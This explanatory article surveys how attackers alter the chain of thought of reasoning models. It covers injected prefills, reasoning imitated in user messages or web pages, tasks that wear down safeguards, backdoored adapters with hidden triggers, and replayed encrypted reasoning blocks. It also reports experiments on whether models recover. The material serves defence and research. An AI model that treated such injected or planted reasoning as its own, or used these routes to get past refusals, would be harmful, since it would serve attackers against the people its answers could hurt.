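# Chain-of-thought attacks on reasoning models aligned with reinforcement learning

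## What is a reasoning model, and how is it aligned with reinforcement learning?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. *Safety in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces these models to OpenAI's o1 series of 2024 and lists DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-1.5 and QwQ as other early examples. Developers make them largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scorer grades the attempts, and each update makes the kinds of attempt that scored higher more likely. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train models to refuse harmful requests, which is a large part of what they mean by alignment.

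A chain-of-thought attack targets the intermediate text. The attacker gets words into the chain of thought, or gets the model to treat other words as part of it. This changes the model's answer, and sometimes the model complies with a request it would otherwise have refused. These attacks are possible because of how language models produce text.

### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability based on all the text so far. The software running the model draws one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. The model has no separate record of which tokens it generated and which someone else typed, so only clues in the text can distinguish them.

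If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, y_T are the tokens of the output, the probability of the whole output is a product with one factor per token:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

A reasoning model's output has two parts, and Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, write it as a pair, the reasoning and the final response. Call them r and a. Collecting the factors that belong to each part gives

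p(r, a | x) = p(r | x) · p(a | x, r)

The chance that the model produces reasoning r and answer a is the chance that it writes r for the prompt, times the chance that it answers a given both the prompt and r. If an outsider writes r, the first factor drops out because the model no longer chooses its reasoning. The answer then depends only on the second factor, with the outsider's text in place of the model's reasoning. Whoever controls r can therefore influence a without changing the model's weights or the user's question.

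As a hypothetical example, suppose that a model given a certain harmful request writes cautious reasoning 98% of the time, and then refuses in 99% of those cases. The other 2% of the time, it writes reasoning that leans towards helping, and then refuses in only 10% of those cases. Overall it refuses about 97% of the time (0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.10), so it would pass an ordinary safety test. But if an outsider supplies the reasoning that leans towards helping, the model refuses only 10% of the time.

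The equation holds for any model, including one that refuses regardless of the reasoning, so that r has no effect on a. We need experiments to measure how much r affects a in real models. An outsider may also write only the opening of the reasoning, in which case the model continues it and may change direction.

### Roles and the trust they carry

When a model is deployed, the application, rather than the model, labels each message with its source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, calls these labels roles. "System" marks messages from OpenAI, "developer" those from a business building an application, "user" those from the person typing, "tool" the output of a program such as a web browser, and "assistant" the model's own writing.

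A message's role determines how much authority its instructions have when they conflict with others. OpenAI's fixed rules rank highest, followed by system messages, developer messages and user messages. Tool output, quoted text and the assistant's own messages have no authority. If a web page contains an instruction, the model should treat it as information and not follow it, unless an instruction with authority requires it to.

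Under this ranking of roles, the chain of thought has no authority to give instructions, because it is the model's own writing. Yet OpenAI also says that the hidden chain of thought guides the model's behaviour, which is the reason for having one. The ranking governs only whose instructions the model follows, and the model relies on its reasoning regardless. Text that ends up in the reasoning therefore doesn't need to contain instructions to affect the answer.

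A label also doesn't prove where text came from. OpenAI notes that developers may send "assistant" messages that the model never generated. Models also sometimes treat text as coming from a source other than the labelled one, which researchers call role confusion.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation around five values, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reported an updated chain of command, OpenAI's name for the ranking of instructions. But in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions line by line and found that ranking "fundamentally unchanged". In one change relevant to attacks, the list of risks now has a separate entry for manipulation by third parties, which the 2025 version had included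 under misaligned goals.

### Three uses of reinforcement learning

A document of this kind describes how the model is meant to behave, and training has to produce that behaviour. Reinforcement learning trains the model on rollouts, which are complete attempts at a prompt that the model samples during training. What the model learns depends on what the scorer rewards, which differs between the main methods.

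The oldest of the three is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the model being aligned is then trained to earn high predicted scores. In practice, another model often does the comparing instead of people. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the preprint on the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model, describes a helpfulness reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of answers that another of the company's models had judged, four times per pair. That reward model scored only the final answer, to interfere less with the reasoning. A separate safety reward model, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe, scored the reasoning and the answer together.

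For mathematics and programming, a scorer can check the result. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the same work, describes training DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way from a base model, without worked examples of reasoning. The model earned reward for a correct final answer, or for code that passed its tests, and for putting its reasoning in the designated place. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. During training, the model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it began to write longer chains of thought and go back over its own steps. The team did not use learned reward models at this stage because these are prone to reward hacking, where the model being trained finds outputs that score well without being good.

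DeepSeek-R1 mixed the two methods. Its last round of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps and used preference-based rewards only in the final 400, again for fear of reward hacking. Guo and colleagues rate the model's built-in safety as moderate, comparable with that of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and acknowledge that jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety training) can succeed against it.

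The third use starts from written rules. In December 2024 OpenAI announced deliberative alignment, the method behind the safety training of its o-series models, and OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) lays out the steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. It gives a model prompts together with the relevant safety rules, and collects reasoning that refers to those rules. It then deletes the rules from the prompts and keeps the reasoning and answers that a reward model rates well.
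3. It trains the model to reproduce these examples token by token, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The model learns both what the rules say and how to reason about them, so that it can recall them later without having them in the prompt.
4. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward model that can consult the rules.

In the last step, the reward model scores responses by how well they follow the written policy. OpenAI contrasts this with human feedback and with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model give feedback according to written principles. OpenAI argues that both methods use the rules only to produce training labels, so the model has to infer the rules from examples. OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at refusing jailbreak prompts, while also rejecting fewer harmless ones. The comparison is dated, since it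 covers models from 2024.

With deliberative alignment, the model works out a refusal partly in r, where it recalls a rule, applies it to the request and concludes that it should refuse. The answer then depends on that text. This should help against a deceptive prompt, since the model has a chance to notice the deception as it reasons, but it is less clear that it helps against an attack in which someone else writes the reasoning.

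*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, gives several reasons why OpenAI's models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Training lags behind revisions, sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident, and can never cover every situation. A model may also give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. OpenAI writes that deliberative alignment helps with this last problem but is "not a complete solution". After the October revision, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), citing Reuters, that OpenAI was exploring new training methods to make models internalise the principles. Anthropic also works from a written document, its constitution for Claude, which in Mowshowitz's reading emphasises character and virtue, while OpenAI's emphasises rules of action.

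### Distilled models

Many of the models in published experiments never went through any of this training directly. They are distilled models, which means that a smaller "student" was trained by supervised fine-tuning to imitate text generated by a stronger "teacher". *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes the best-known family, DeepSeek-R1-Distill. DeepSeek started with existing open models from the Qwen and Llama families, of 1.5 billion parameters and up, and fine-tuned the Qwen students on about 800,000 samples curated with R1. It found that this worked better than its attempts to run reinforcement learning on small models.

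In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own attempts and a scorer grades them, so training penalizes the model's own mistakes. In distillation, a student model learns to predict each next token of finished transcripts. It can learn to imitate careful reasoning, including the habit of stopping to check, without its own checking ever being graded. A weakness in a distilled model is therefore only indirect evidence about models aligned with reinforcement learning. Peng and colleagues measured the effect of altered reasoning on five distilled DeepSeek models and one Qwen3 model. They then ran reinforcement learning on two of the distilled models, which provides more direct evidence. They chose these two partly because the models' safety training was known to be limited.

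Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, studied what is lost when safety reasoning is passed from a teacher model to a student model. They used seven teachers and six students, with students of up to 14 billion parameters. A bigger or safer teacher did not reliably produce a safer student, and the safety gap between teacher and student persisted after a further round of reinforcement learning. The students' token probabilities were also closer to those of the same models before fine-tuning in unsafe answers than in safe ones. Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the old behaviour persists despite the new reasoning.

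To test the idea, they sampled eight answers to each prompt and kept the one whose internal representation was least like the original model's. This cut successful attacks by 35.4% on average on one benchmark, so the link to the original model looks real. The paper calls the loss of general ability minimal, but scores fell by 7.6% on a mathematics test and 11.4% on a test of general knowledge.

### Measuring an attack

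This research often uses two measures. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. The safety score is the share of answers to harmful requests that a judge, usually another language model, rates as safe. If every unsafe answer counts as a successful attack and every safe one as a failure, the two add up to 100%. Both are averages over attempts, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. At a 10% success rate, ten independent attempts give about a 65% chance of at least one success.

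A jailbreak's reported success rate depends on what counts as success. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) argued that much of the earlier literature measured success poorly, because many studies counted any failure to refuse, even if the answer was useless. When they tried to reproduce a published 43% success rate against GPT-4, the outputs were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They also found that jailbreaks tend to make a model less capable, so an attack that gets past the refusal may also make the answer worse.

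Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, contains 313 harmful requests in six categories: illegal goods and services, non-violent crimes, hate and discrimination, disinformation, violence, and sexual content. The major providers' models refused all of them when asked plainly, and each has an answer that a person could check. A language model grades each response by the formula

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

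Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms are ratings on a five-point scale, converted to run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, as does a willing answer with nothing usable in it. A response rated 4 for being specific and 3 for being convincing scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.625. Souly and colleagues checked the grader against human ratings of 1,361 responses. Its scores were 0.012 too high on average, whereas a simple search for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.484.

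Later papers often use StrongREJECT's 313 requests without its scoring formula, so two results "on StrongREJECT" may have little in common beyond the questions. Peng and colleagues ask GPT-4o whether each final answer is safe, yes or no, and report the percentage. Pathmanathan and Huang report an attack success rate, using a Llama safety classifier as the judge. They also used that classifier as the reward in reinforcement learning, so their student models had been trained to score well on it.

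## How can outside text get into a model's reasoning?

Published attacks on the chain of thought enter at five points. The formula p(r, a | x) = p(r | x) · p(a | x, r) helps distinguish them, where x is the text the model reads, r is its reasoning and a is its answer. With injected reasoning, the attacker writes part of r. With imitated reasoning, the attacker can only add to x, but makes the addition look like r. Other attacks use x to set a task that draws out the model's own reasoning until its safeguards weaken. Tampering with the model's weights changes p, so the same request produces different reasoning. Finally, a long conversation carries reasoning from earlier turns forward into x, and an attacker may be able to interfere with that stored copy.

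| Route | What the attacker controls | Access needed | Who is exposed | What the provider can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected reasoning | Part or all of the chain of thought | An interface that accepts caller-written reasoning, or a copy of the weights | People whom the answer could harm | Refuse caller-written reasoning, but only on its own servers |
| Imitated reasoning | A user message, or text that a tool returns | An ordinary account, or a web page or file that the model will read | People whom the answer could harm; users whose model reads untrusted text | Strip reserved markers from input; keep sources correctly labelled |
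| Reasoning drawn out by a task | The task | An ordinary account, or text that the model will read | People whom the answer could harm; whoever pays for the computation | Cap the length; monitor the reasoning and the answer |
| Tampered weights | Added weights, their training data and a trigger | A place to publish files that others will install | People who install the files, and their users | Very little; hosting sites can remove reported files |
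| Stored reasoning | Encrypted reasoning that an application sends back | An account with the provider, or a place to publish conversation logs | People who publish or reuse logs; the provider | Tie each block to one conversation, model and account |

In many of these attacks, the user is the attacker and wants something the model should refuse, which puts other people at risk. In others, the user is the victim, for instance when an assistant reads a web page that an attacker has prepared. Protections built into an application can help in the second case, because victims will gladly use them, but a user who is an attacker will choose or write an application without them.

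### Injected reasoning

To inject reasoning, an attacker has to write where the model's own chain of thought goes. Attackers usually do this with a prefill, an opening that the caller writes and the model must continue. Developers have used prefills for harmless purposes, such as starting an answer in a required format. But altered reasoning can change a model's answers. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which models dropped correct steps after someone changed the results in a written-out calculation.

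A provider that runs the model itself can refuse such text. According to *Thinking*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude 4.6 and later models reject any request that ends with a prefill. Earlier Claude models reject prefills only while reasoning is switched on. Callers can't rewrite reasoning from earlier in the conversation either. Anthropic returns each block of reasoning with a signature, an encrypted copy of the full text, and uses it to verify that Claude produced the block. If the readable part of a block came back empty and the caller fills it in, the server ignores the added text and restores the original from the encrypted copy.

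None of this helps with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks people who run its open-weight model on their own machines to discard old reasoning once the model has given a final answer, but to keep it while the model is still making tool calls. OpenAI can't enforce this, because the operator handles the raw text and decides what the model sees. OpenAI doesn't offer this kind of access on the models it hosts. A business that hosts an open-weight model for customers could also refuse prefills, but no host can block them on a private copy, where any resistance has to come from the model's training.

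### Imitated reasoning

An attacker needs much less access to use imitated reasoning. They can type it into an ordinary message or put it in a web page, file or email that the model will read through a tool. According to Wang and colleagues, an early version of the attack cut refusals from 98% to below 2% on models including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

The software that assembles a conversation uses reserved markers to show where each message, and the model's reasoning, begins and ends. If a user's message could carry working copies of those markers, the user could inject text labeled as the model's own reasoning instead of just imitating it. Providers can address this fairly cleanly by stripping the markers from incoming text or converting them to ordinary characters. They publish little about this filtering, so outsiders can't easily judge how thoroughly each provider does it. Filtering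 also doesn't stop text that merely reads like reasoning, which can still cause role confusion.

Correct labels still matter, and they depend partly on application developers. *Preserved thinking*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, tells developers that if the user wouldn't expect Claude to trust a file, they should send it only as a tool result. Under a ranking like OpenAI's, tool results have no authority to give instructions. A developer who pasted the same file into a user message would give it the user's authority.

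Anthropic also advises developers who delete injected text from a conversation to delete every block of reasoning that came after it. One good reason is that the model may have repeated the text or built on it in those blocks. The model wrote them and their signatures are valid, so checking who wrote them would not reveal the attacker's influence.

### Reasoning that a task draws out

Some attacks add no outside text to the chain of thought. The attacker chooses a task, and the model's safeguards weaken as it writes all of the reasoning itself. In an April 2025 survey, Wang and colleagues describe one attack that recasts a harmful request as a series of harmless-looking reasoning problems over several turns. It had reported success rates of up to 96%, but on models that are now old. Experiments have also given conflicting results on whether more reasoning makes a model easier or harder to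 attack.

A related kind of attack tries to raise the cost of using a model. Reasoning models already tend to use too many tokens on easy questions, up to 70 times as many as necessary in one benchmark. Wang and colleagues cite work in which researchers planted distracting problems in text that a model would read while doing another task. The resulting answer isn't necessarily harmful, but it takes longer and costs the user more.

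Because the model generates the reasoning itself, a provider can't filter it by origin and has to rely on limits and monitoring. Developers can cap the total number of tokens, but the cap has to leave enough for legitimate tasks. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, in a version from June 2026, recommends setting aside at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when starting out. A limit that high does more to control spending than to prevent a harmful answer.

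Monitoring checks what the model does, regardless of how the attacker got in. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was released in September with a monitor that looks for signs of misalignment while the model works as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools. The monitor can raise an alert or stop the conversation for review. It doesn't approve each step in advance, so the model may already have acted by the time the monitor reacts.

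### Tampered weights

An attacker can also change the model. In a backdoor attack, someone trains a model to behave normally until a particular trigger appears in its input, and then to do what the attacker wants. Researchers have built backdoors that act on the reasoning as well as the answer. Several of the examples that Wang and colleagues collected produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning, and one makes the model skip its reasoning.

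*Unreal Thinking* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a model might reach its victims. The attacker publishes an adapter, a small file of extra weights that people attach to an open-weight model, and advertises it as an improvement, such as better reasoning in a specialist field. The original weights are unchanged. A user downloads the model and the adapter from different places and combines them, with no reliable way to check where the adapter came from. The combined model looks normal unless the trigger is present, in which case both its chain of thought and its answer follow the attacker's design.

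Chang and colleagues got this to work on several open-weight models, so the scenario is technically realistic, but their experiments don't address whether anyone has been fooled by such an adapter in practice. The company that released the original model can do little, because its files are intact and it doesn't run the combined model. A hosting site can remove an adapter after a report, but copies may remain on mirror sites or be shared directly between people. Chang and colleagues also tried to weaken a backdoor without finding its trigger, by further training on examples of safety-conscious reasoning. That helps only someone who suspects a problem or retrains every adapter as a precaution. People who use a model through its developer's service don't face this risk, because the attacker in this scenario has no access to the provider's servers.

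### Stored reasoning

An application usually resends the whole conversation with each request. If the model has paused mid-task, say to wait for a search result, it also needs the reasoning it wrote before the pause. The provider can keep that reasoning on its own servers, and OpenAI lets an application refer to it by an identifier. But some customers don't allow the provider to retain their data, so their applications must keep the reasoning and send it back. The provider encrypts the reasoning before handing it over, to avoid revealing the text. Anthropic also gives applications encrypted reasoning, and so does Google, as its *Thought signatures* describes.

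The encryption stops the application from reading the reasoning, and a provider can check that one of its own models wrote it. Neither measure shows that the reasoning belongs to the conversation it arrives in. In a May 2026 blog post, *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*, the cryptographer Matthew Green described a weekend he spent examining these blocks and warned readers to keep their expectations low. On August 11 he added that a group of European researchers had turned the idea into "a real working attack".

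Schneier (2026), in *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces*, reprinted the abstract of the group's paper. The researchers found that encrypted blocks were interchangeable between sessions, users and models of the same provider. This let them recover a strong model's hidden reasoning through a weaker, less protected model, which they demonstrated on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They also decoded 315,320 blocks from conversation logs that developers had posted publicly without being able to see what the blocks contained, and found 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials. In some cases the hidden reasoning contained hazardous information even though the visible answer was a refusal.

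The fourth finding, unlike those three, concerns text getting into the chain rather than out of it. An attacker could hide malicious instructions inside an encrypted block and publish it as part of an agent's log. Anyone who reused the log would pass the instructions to a model without being able to read them. The researchers informed the providers before publishing their findings and proposed cryptographic and system-level fixes.

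Anthropic has since added a check to its API, the interface through which applications reach its models. According to *Preserved thinking*, a help-centre article with the same title as the developer page, the API now checks whether a block of reasoning comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. If any of these has changed, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to let the API drop the reasoning and continue. The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts opened since August 31, 2026.

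Anthropic also restricts which models and accounts can read reasoning. For example, Fable 5.2 can read reasoning from Opus 5.5 on some platforms, but Opus 5.5 can't read reasoning from Fable 5.2. This protects the stronger model's reasoning from exposure through the weaker one. For four of the newest models, reasoning can be read only in the account that created it or a linked one, which limits the damage when someone shares or leaks a log.

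Anthropic says it made the change mainly to prevent illicit distillation, because editing earlier messages could get Claude to print its reasoning. The company doesn't mention the August paper, and the timing suggests a connection but doesn't establish one. Checking that reasoning hasn't been moved between conversations also makes it harder to plant a reasoning block in someone else's conversation. However, legitimate applications that shorten old messages, insert reminders or change tools partway through a conversation may stop working until developers adapt them.

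There is less public information about the other two companies, Google and OpenAI. As of late August 2026, Google required a valid signature for tool calls in the current turn, but it didn't check signatures from earlier turns or require them for plain text. It also allowed an exception for tool calls imported from elsewhere, though it strongly discouraged developers from using it. These rules don't tie reasoning to one conversation. OpenAI lists no change of that kind between August and November 5, 2026, though it could have fixed a flaw on its servers without telling developers.

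### Why hiding the chain closes only some routes

The large providers hide the raw chain of thought from users. Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model, and OpenAI also offers summaries. Hiding the chain combines two restrictions that people often treat as one, since users can neither read the reasoning nor write it. Only the restriction on writing stops injected reasoning, and a provider could enforce it while showing users the whole chain.

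Hiding a model's chain of thought may make it somewhat harder to imitate, since the attacker has less to copy. But the attacker can still send messages or prepare a web page, and can get some idea of what the reasoning looks like from summaries and open-weight models. Hiding the chain helps even less against a task that leads the model astray, because the attacker never needs to see the chain. It also prevents an honest user from noticing that the reasoning has gone wrong. When the attacker has tampered with the weights, the victim runs the model and can usually read its reasoning in full, but Chang and colleagues warn that a plausible chain may reassure the victim when it shouldn't.

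Outside text can get in through stored reasoning partly because providers encrypt the blocks to keep applications from reading them. The encryption also prevents developers from checking a block for planted instructions before sending it on. Keeping all reasoning on the provider's servers would avoid the problem, but customers who don't let the provider retain their data can't use that option.

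## Does altered reasoning change the answer, and when does the model recover?

In most experiments on this question, researchers supply part of the chain of thought and let the model write the rest. Call the supplied text s, the model's continuation c and its answer a. The formula for the reasoning and the answer then becomes

p(c, a | x, s) = p(c | x, s) · p(a | x, s, c)

The model has two chances to recover from a bad s, one for each factor. It can abandon s as it continues reasoning, or it can finish a flawed chain of thought and still give a sound answer to the original question. Researchers can measure how often it does neither by running the same prompt x with and without s.

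### A harmless example

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, ran this comparison on harmless questions. They asked three open-weight models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. These questions have no single right answer, but the models answer them consistently. Albert Einstein, for example, appears in over 99% of the lists of scientists. Hao and colleagues chose 50 questions, each with one item that the models nearly always name. They then added a short passage to the chain of thought, arguing that this item should be left out.

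Hao and colleagues wrote two passages for each question, one with a blatantly bad reason for leaving out an item (a hatred of human beings) and one with a plausible reason (for instance, that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name). Each model answered each question 100 times with each passage and 100 times without one, for a total of 45,000 answers. After the runs with a passage, the researchers asked the model why it had left the item out.

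| Model | Named the item, unaltered | Named it after a blatant reason | Named it after a plausible reason | Admitted the blatant reason | Admitted the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The share of answers naming the item fell by 56 to 93 percentage points when the passage was injected. (Hao and colleagues give the range as 73 to 92, which leaves out DeepSeek-R1's smaller fall after plausible reasons were injected.) The passage was the only difference between the runs, so it must have caused the fall. The chain of thought therefore affects the answer for questions of this kind.

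The size of the effect varied a lot from question to question, especially for DeepSeek-R1. It also depended on the list's length. In a smaller test with ten questions, the item stayed in 35% of five-item lists and 48% of eight-item lists despite a plausible argument against it.

This experiment supports only limited conclusions, because a model has no strong reason to insist on Einstein, and the passages stated an intention to omit him as well as a reason for doing so. Hao and colleagues also tested one such passage on DeepSeek-R1, placing it in the user's message, the system message or the chain of thought. The model dropped Abraham Lincoln from a list of important presidents every time. It attributed the omission to the user when the passage was in the user's message, but treated it as its own choice when the passage was in the chain of thought, which looks like role confusion.

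The last two columns of the table matter for detecting an attack by asking the model about it. The models seldom gave the blatant reason, and usually offered an unrelated one, such as a wish to cover more fields of science. Hao and colleagues also found that Qwen3-8B's internal activity during these explanations partly matched patterns associated with flattery, with correlations of up to 0.56. This is weak evidence about the cause, because 0.56 is the highest value among 50 items in one model.

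The admission rates have their own problems. An answer counted as an admission only if it restated the injected reason and presented it as the model's own, which excluded vague acknowledgements. In the full transcripts that Hao and colleagues print, the system message tells the model that users can't see its reasoning, which may encourage concealment.

The denominator for the admission rates may also be too large. The method section describes asking the follow-up question only when the item was missing, but the total of 30,000 follow-up answers equals the number of altered runs, including those that kept the item and so had no omission to explain. If none of those runs produced an admission, DeepSeek-R1's rate for plausible reasons would rise from 35% to 63% of the answers that changed. The rates for blatant reasons would stay below 20% for all three models.

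### Continuing another model's reasoning

Training a model to refuse harmful requests may help it resist altered reasoning. Peng and colleagues tested this on the 313 requests from StrongREJECT. They took the opening of the reasoning that their least safe model had written for each request and made the other models continue from it. They then did the same with openings from the safest of their distilled models. The table gives the safety scores.

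| Model | Own reasoning | Opening from the 1.5B model | Opening from the 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 14.0 | 13.3 | 51.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 35.9 | 20.8 | 63.6 |
| Distilled Llama, 8B | 57.8 | 45.1 | 71.2 |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 67.8 | 47.6 | 69.3 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 72.2 | 35.1 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.2 | 76.7 | 84.4 |

Peng and colleagues report that the distilled models' scores fell by an average of 36.4% after the unsafe openings and rose by an average of 91.7% after the safer ones. Both figures average each model's change as a percentage of its own starting score. The smallest model rose from 14.0 to 51.1, a gain of 37 points, or 265%. The other three models in that average gained 77%, 23% and 2%, so the smallest model accounts for most of the 91.7% figure. In percentage points, the average fall was 21.3 and the average rise was 19.9, so the two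 effects were about equally large. The 14B model's gain amounts to five requests out of 313 and could easily be chance.

As a control, the 1.5B and 32B models each also continued from their own openings, and their scores moved by only 0.7 and 2.2 points. Restarting a model partway through its reasoning therefore has little effect in itself, and the differences in the table come from what the opening contains.

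Qwen3-4B, the only model from outside the distilled family, lost about 19 points after the unsafe openings and 11 after the safe ones. The safe openings came from the 32B model, which is safe only by the standards of its own family and scores 72.2, well below Qwen3-4B's 95.2. They lowered Qwen3-4B's score towards the 32B model's, just as they raised the scores of weaker models.

Peng and colleagues also tested the same two models on XSTest, a set of harmless requests on which a higher score means the model helps more often. Openings from the 32B model raised Qwen3-4B's score from 84.0 to 93.2, while openings from Qwen3-4B lowered the 32B model's score from 97.2 to 88.0. The 32B model's openings therefore made Qwen3-4B less likely to refuse harmless requests as well as less safe. They seem to have made it more willing to help in general, rather than better or worse at judging which requests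 are harmful.

The effect looks much smaller in mathematics. After openings from the 1.5B model, the other four distilled models lost an average of 3.6 points on a set of 500 problems, compared with 21.3 points in safety. Openings from the 32B model added an average of 9.3 points to the four smaller models. The smaller loss in mathematics might mean that models correct bad mathematics more readily than unsafe reasoning.

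But the 1.5B model is nearly as good as the four larger models at mathematics (77.8 against their unaided average of 85.6) and far worse at safety (14.0 against 58.4). In both subjects, its openings lowered their average by a little less than half of the gap. This is a rough comparison based on one source model, but it gives no sign that mathematics is more resistant than safety.

### When models recover

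In a much larger experiment, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found that models usually recover (*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*). They tested nine open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters on problems in mathematics, science and logic. For each problem, they took a correct chain of thought that the model had written, altered it at one of five points between 10% and 90% of the way through, and deleted everything after that point. The same model then continued the altered chain eight times, which produced about 2.9 million chains in total.

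The reasoning was altered in seven ways. Two were harmless: a correct next step written by another model, and a paraphrase of all the reasoning so far. Two added noise, either random characters or an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. The other three could mislead the model: a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, or the start of reasoning about another topic. Every alteration except the paraphrase affected a single step.

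Von Recum's team counted a problem as recovered if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. Most models recovered on close to 100% of problems for most alterations, and this was true in all three subjects. Early alterations reduced recovery more than late ones. The smallest model, the distilled Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters, always recovered least.

Most of the models also withstood repeated errors. On the logic problems, von Recum's team inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. After five wrong steps, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, was right 99.1% of the time. The distilled 7B model's accuracy fell from 94.2% after one wrong step to 84.9% after five, and the 1.5B model's fell from 63.4% to 45.6%.

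In another test, a model continued reasoning that a different model had written. QwQ-32B recovered on 97% of problems when it took over from the 1.5B model. The 1.5B model recovered on 67% when it took over from QwQ-32B, barely more than the 65% it reached with its own reasoning. In this test, the ability of the model that continued mattered far more than where the reasoning came from. Peng and colleagues found that the source had a much stronger effect, but their openings differed in quality, whereas every chain in von Recum's test had originally led to a correct answer.

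A year earlier, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported sharply different results in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* They also gave models problems in mathematics, science and programming, but supplied the start of the chain of thought. The supplied text was either rambling without content, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly changed version of the question, or a wrong solution to the right question. Distilled DeepSeek models of 7 to 70 billion parameters did worse after all four. In the most extreme case, a model lost 92% of its original accuracy.

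The failures didn't come from an inability to recognise bad reasoning. When Yang and colleagues showed the models the same passages and asked whether they would help, the larger models identified the irrelevant ones almost perfectly. They could classify a passage as irrelevant when asked, and yet they carried on with it when it was already in their chain of thought. (The models were much worse at spotting wrong solutions to the right question, which takes real checking.)

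### Doubt, style and the cost of recovery

In the 2026 experiment, models that recovered often began by generating text that expressed doubt. In one example, the distilled 14B model was solving a problem about a two-digit number when a Wikipedia passage on American slavery appeared in its reasoning. The model wrote that the passage was about the Civil War and then returned to the problem.

Von Recum and colleagues had a language model mark which of the 20 sentences after each alteration questioned the earlier reasoning. In unaltered chains, about 15% of sentences expressed such doubt. The share jumped after an alteration, most of all after noise and misleading text, and returned to normal within about five sentences. Doubt was slightly more common in chains that ended with the right answer. This is consistent with doubt helping the model recover, but a model that is going to recover anyway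 might also express more doubt.

Adding doubt deliberately is a better test. On the logic problems, von Recum's team added a brief expression of doubt after the alteration and let the model continue. When the alteration was an early switch to an unrelated topic, the share of problems recovered rose by 20.5 percentage points. When it was a wrong step, the share rose by less than one point, but most models already recovered from wrong steps more than 94% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

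Yang and colleagues tried the same kind of prompt, and accuracy clearly improved. The gains were largest when the supplied text solved the question wrongly or fully solved a changed version of it, but accuracy in those two cases still reached at most about half of what the models achieved unaided. A general instruction to look for and correct mistakes made almost no difference.

Their inspection of individual chains suggests that doubt helps mainly when it leads the model back to what the user asked. They read 30 failures by the 70B model after short irrelevant passages, and found that it had expressed doubt at least once in 29 of them, but was checking details of the wrong problem. They also read 30 successes. In 16, the model recognised during its reasoning that it was on the wrong question. In nine, it returned to the right question only in its answer. The other five were lucky guesses.

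Paraphrasing, by contrast, reduced expressions of doubt. Only about 7% of sentences in the paraphrased text supplied by von Recum's team expressed doubt, and the share stayed almost as low when the model continued. The paraphrase was meant to preserve the content, but it reduced accuracy more consistently than any other alteration, including outright errors. Von Recum's team argues that paraphrasing removes hedges and self-corrections, and that the model then continues in the same assured style and checks its reasoning less.

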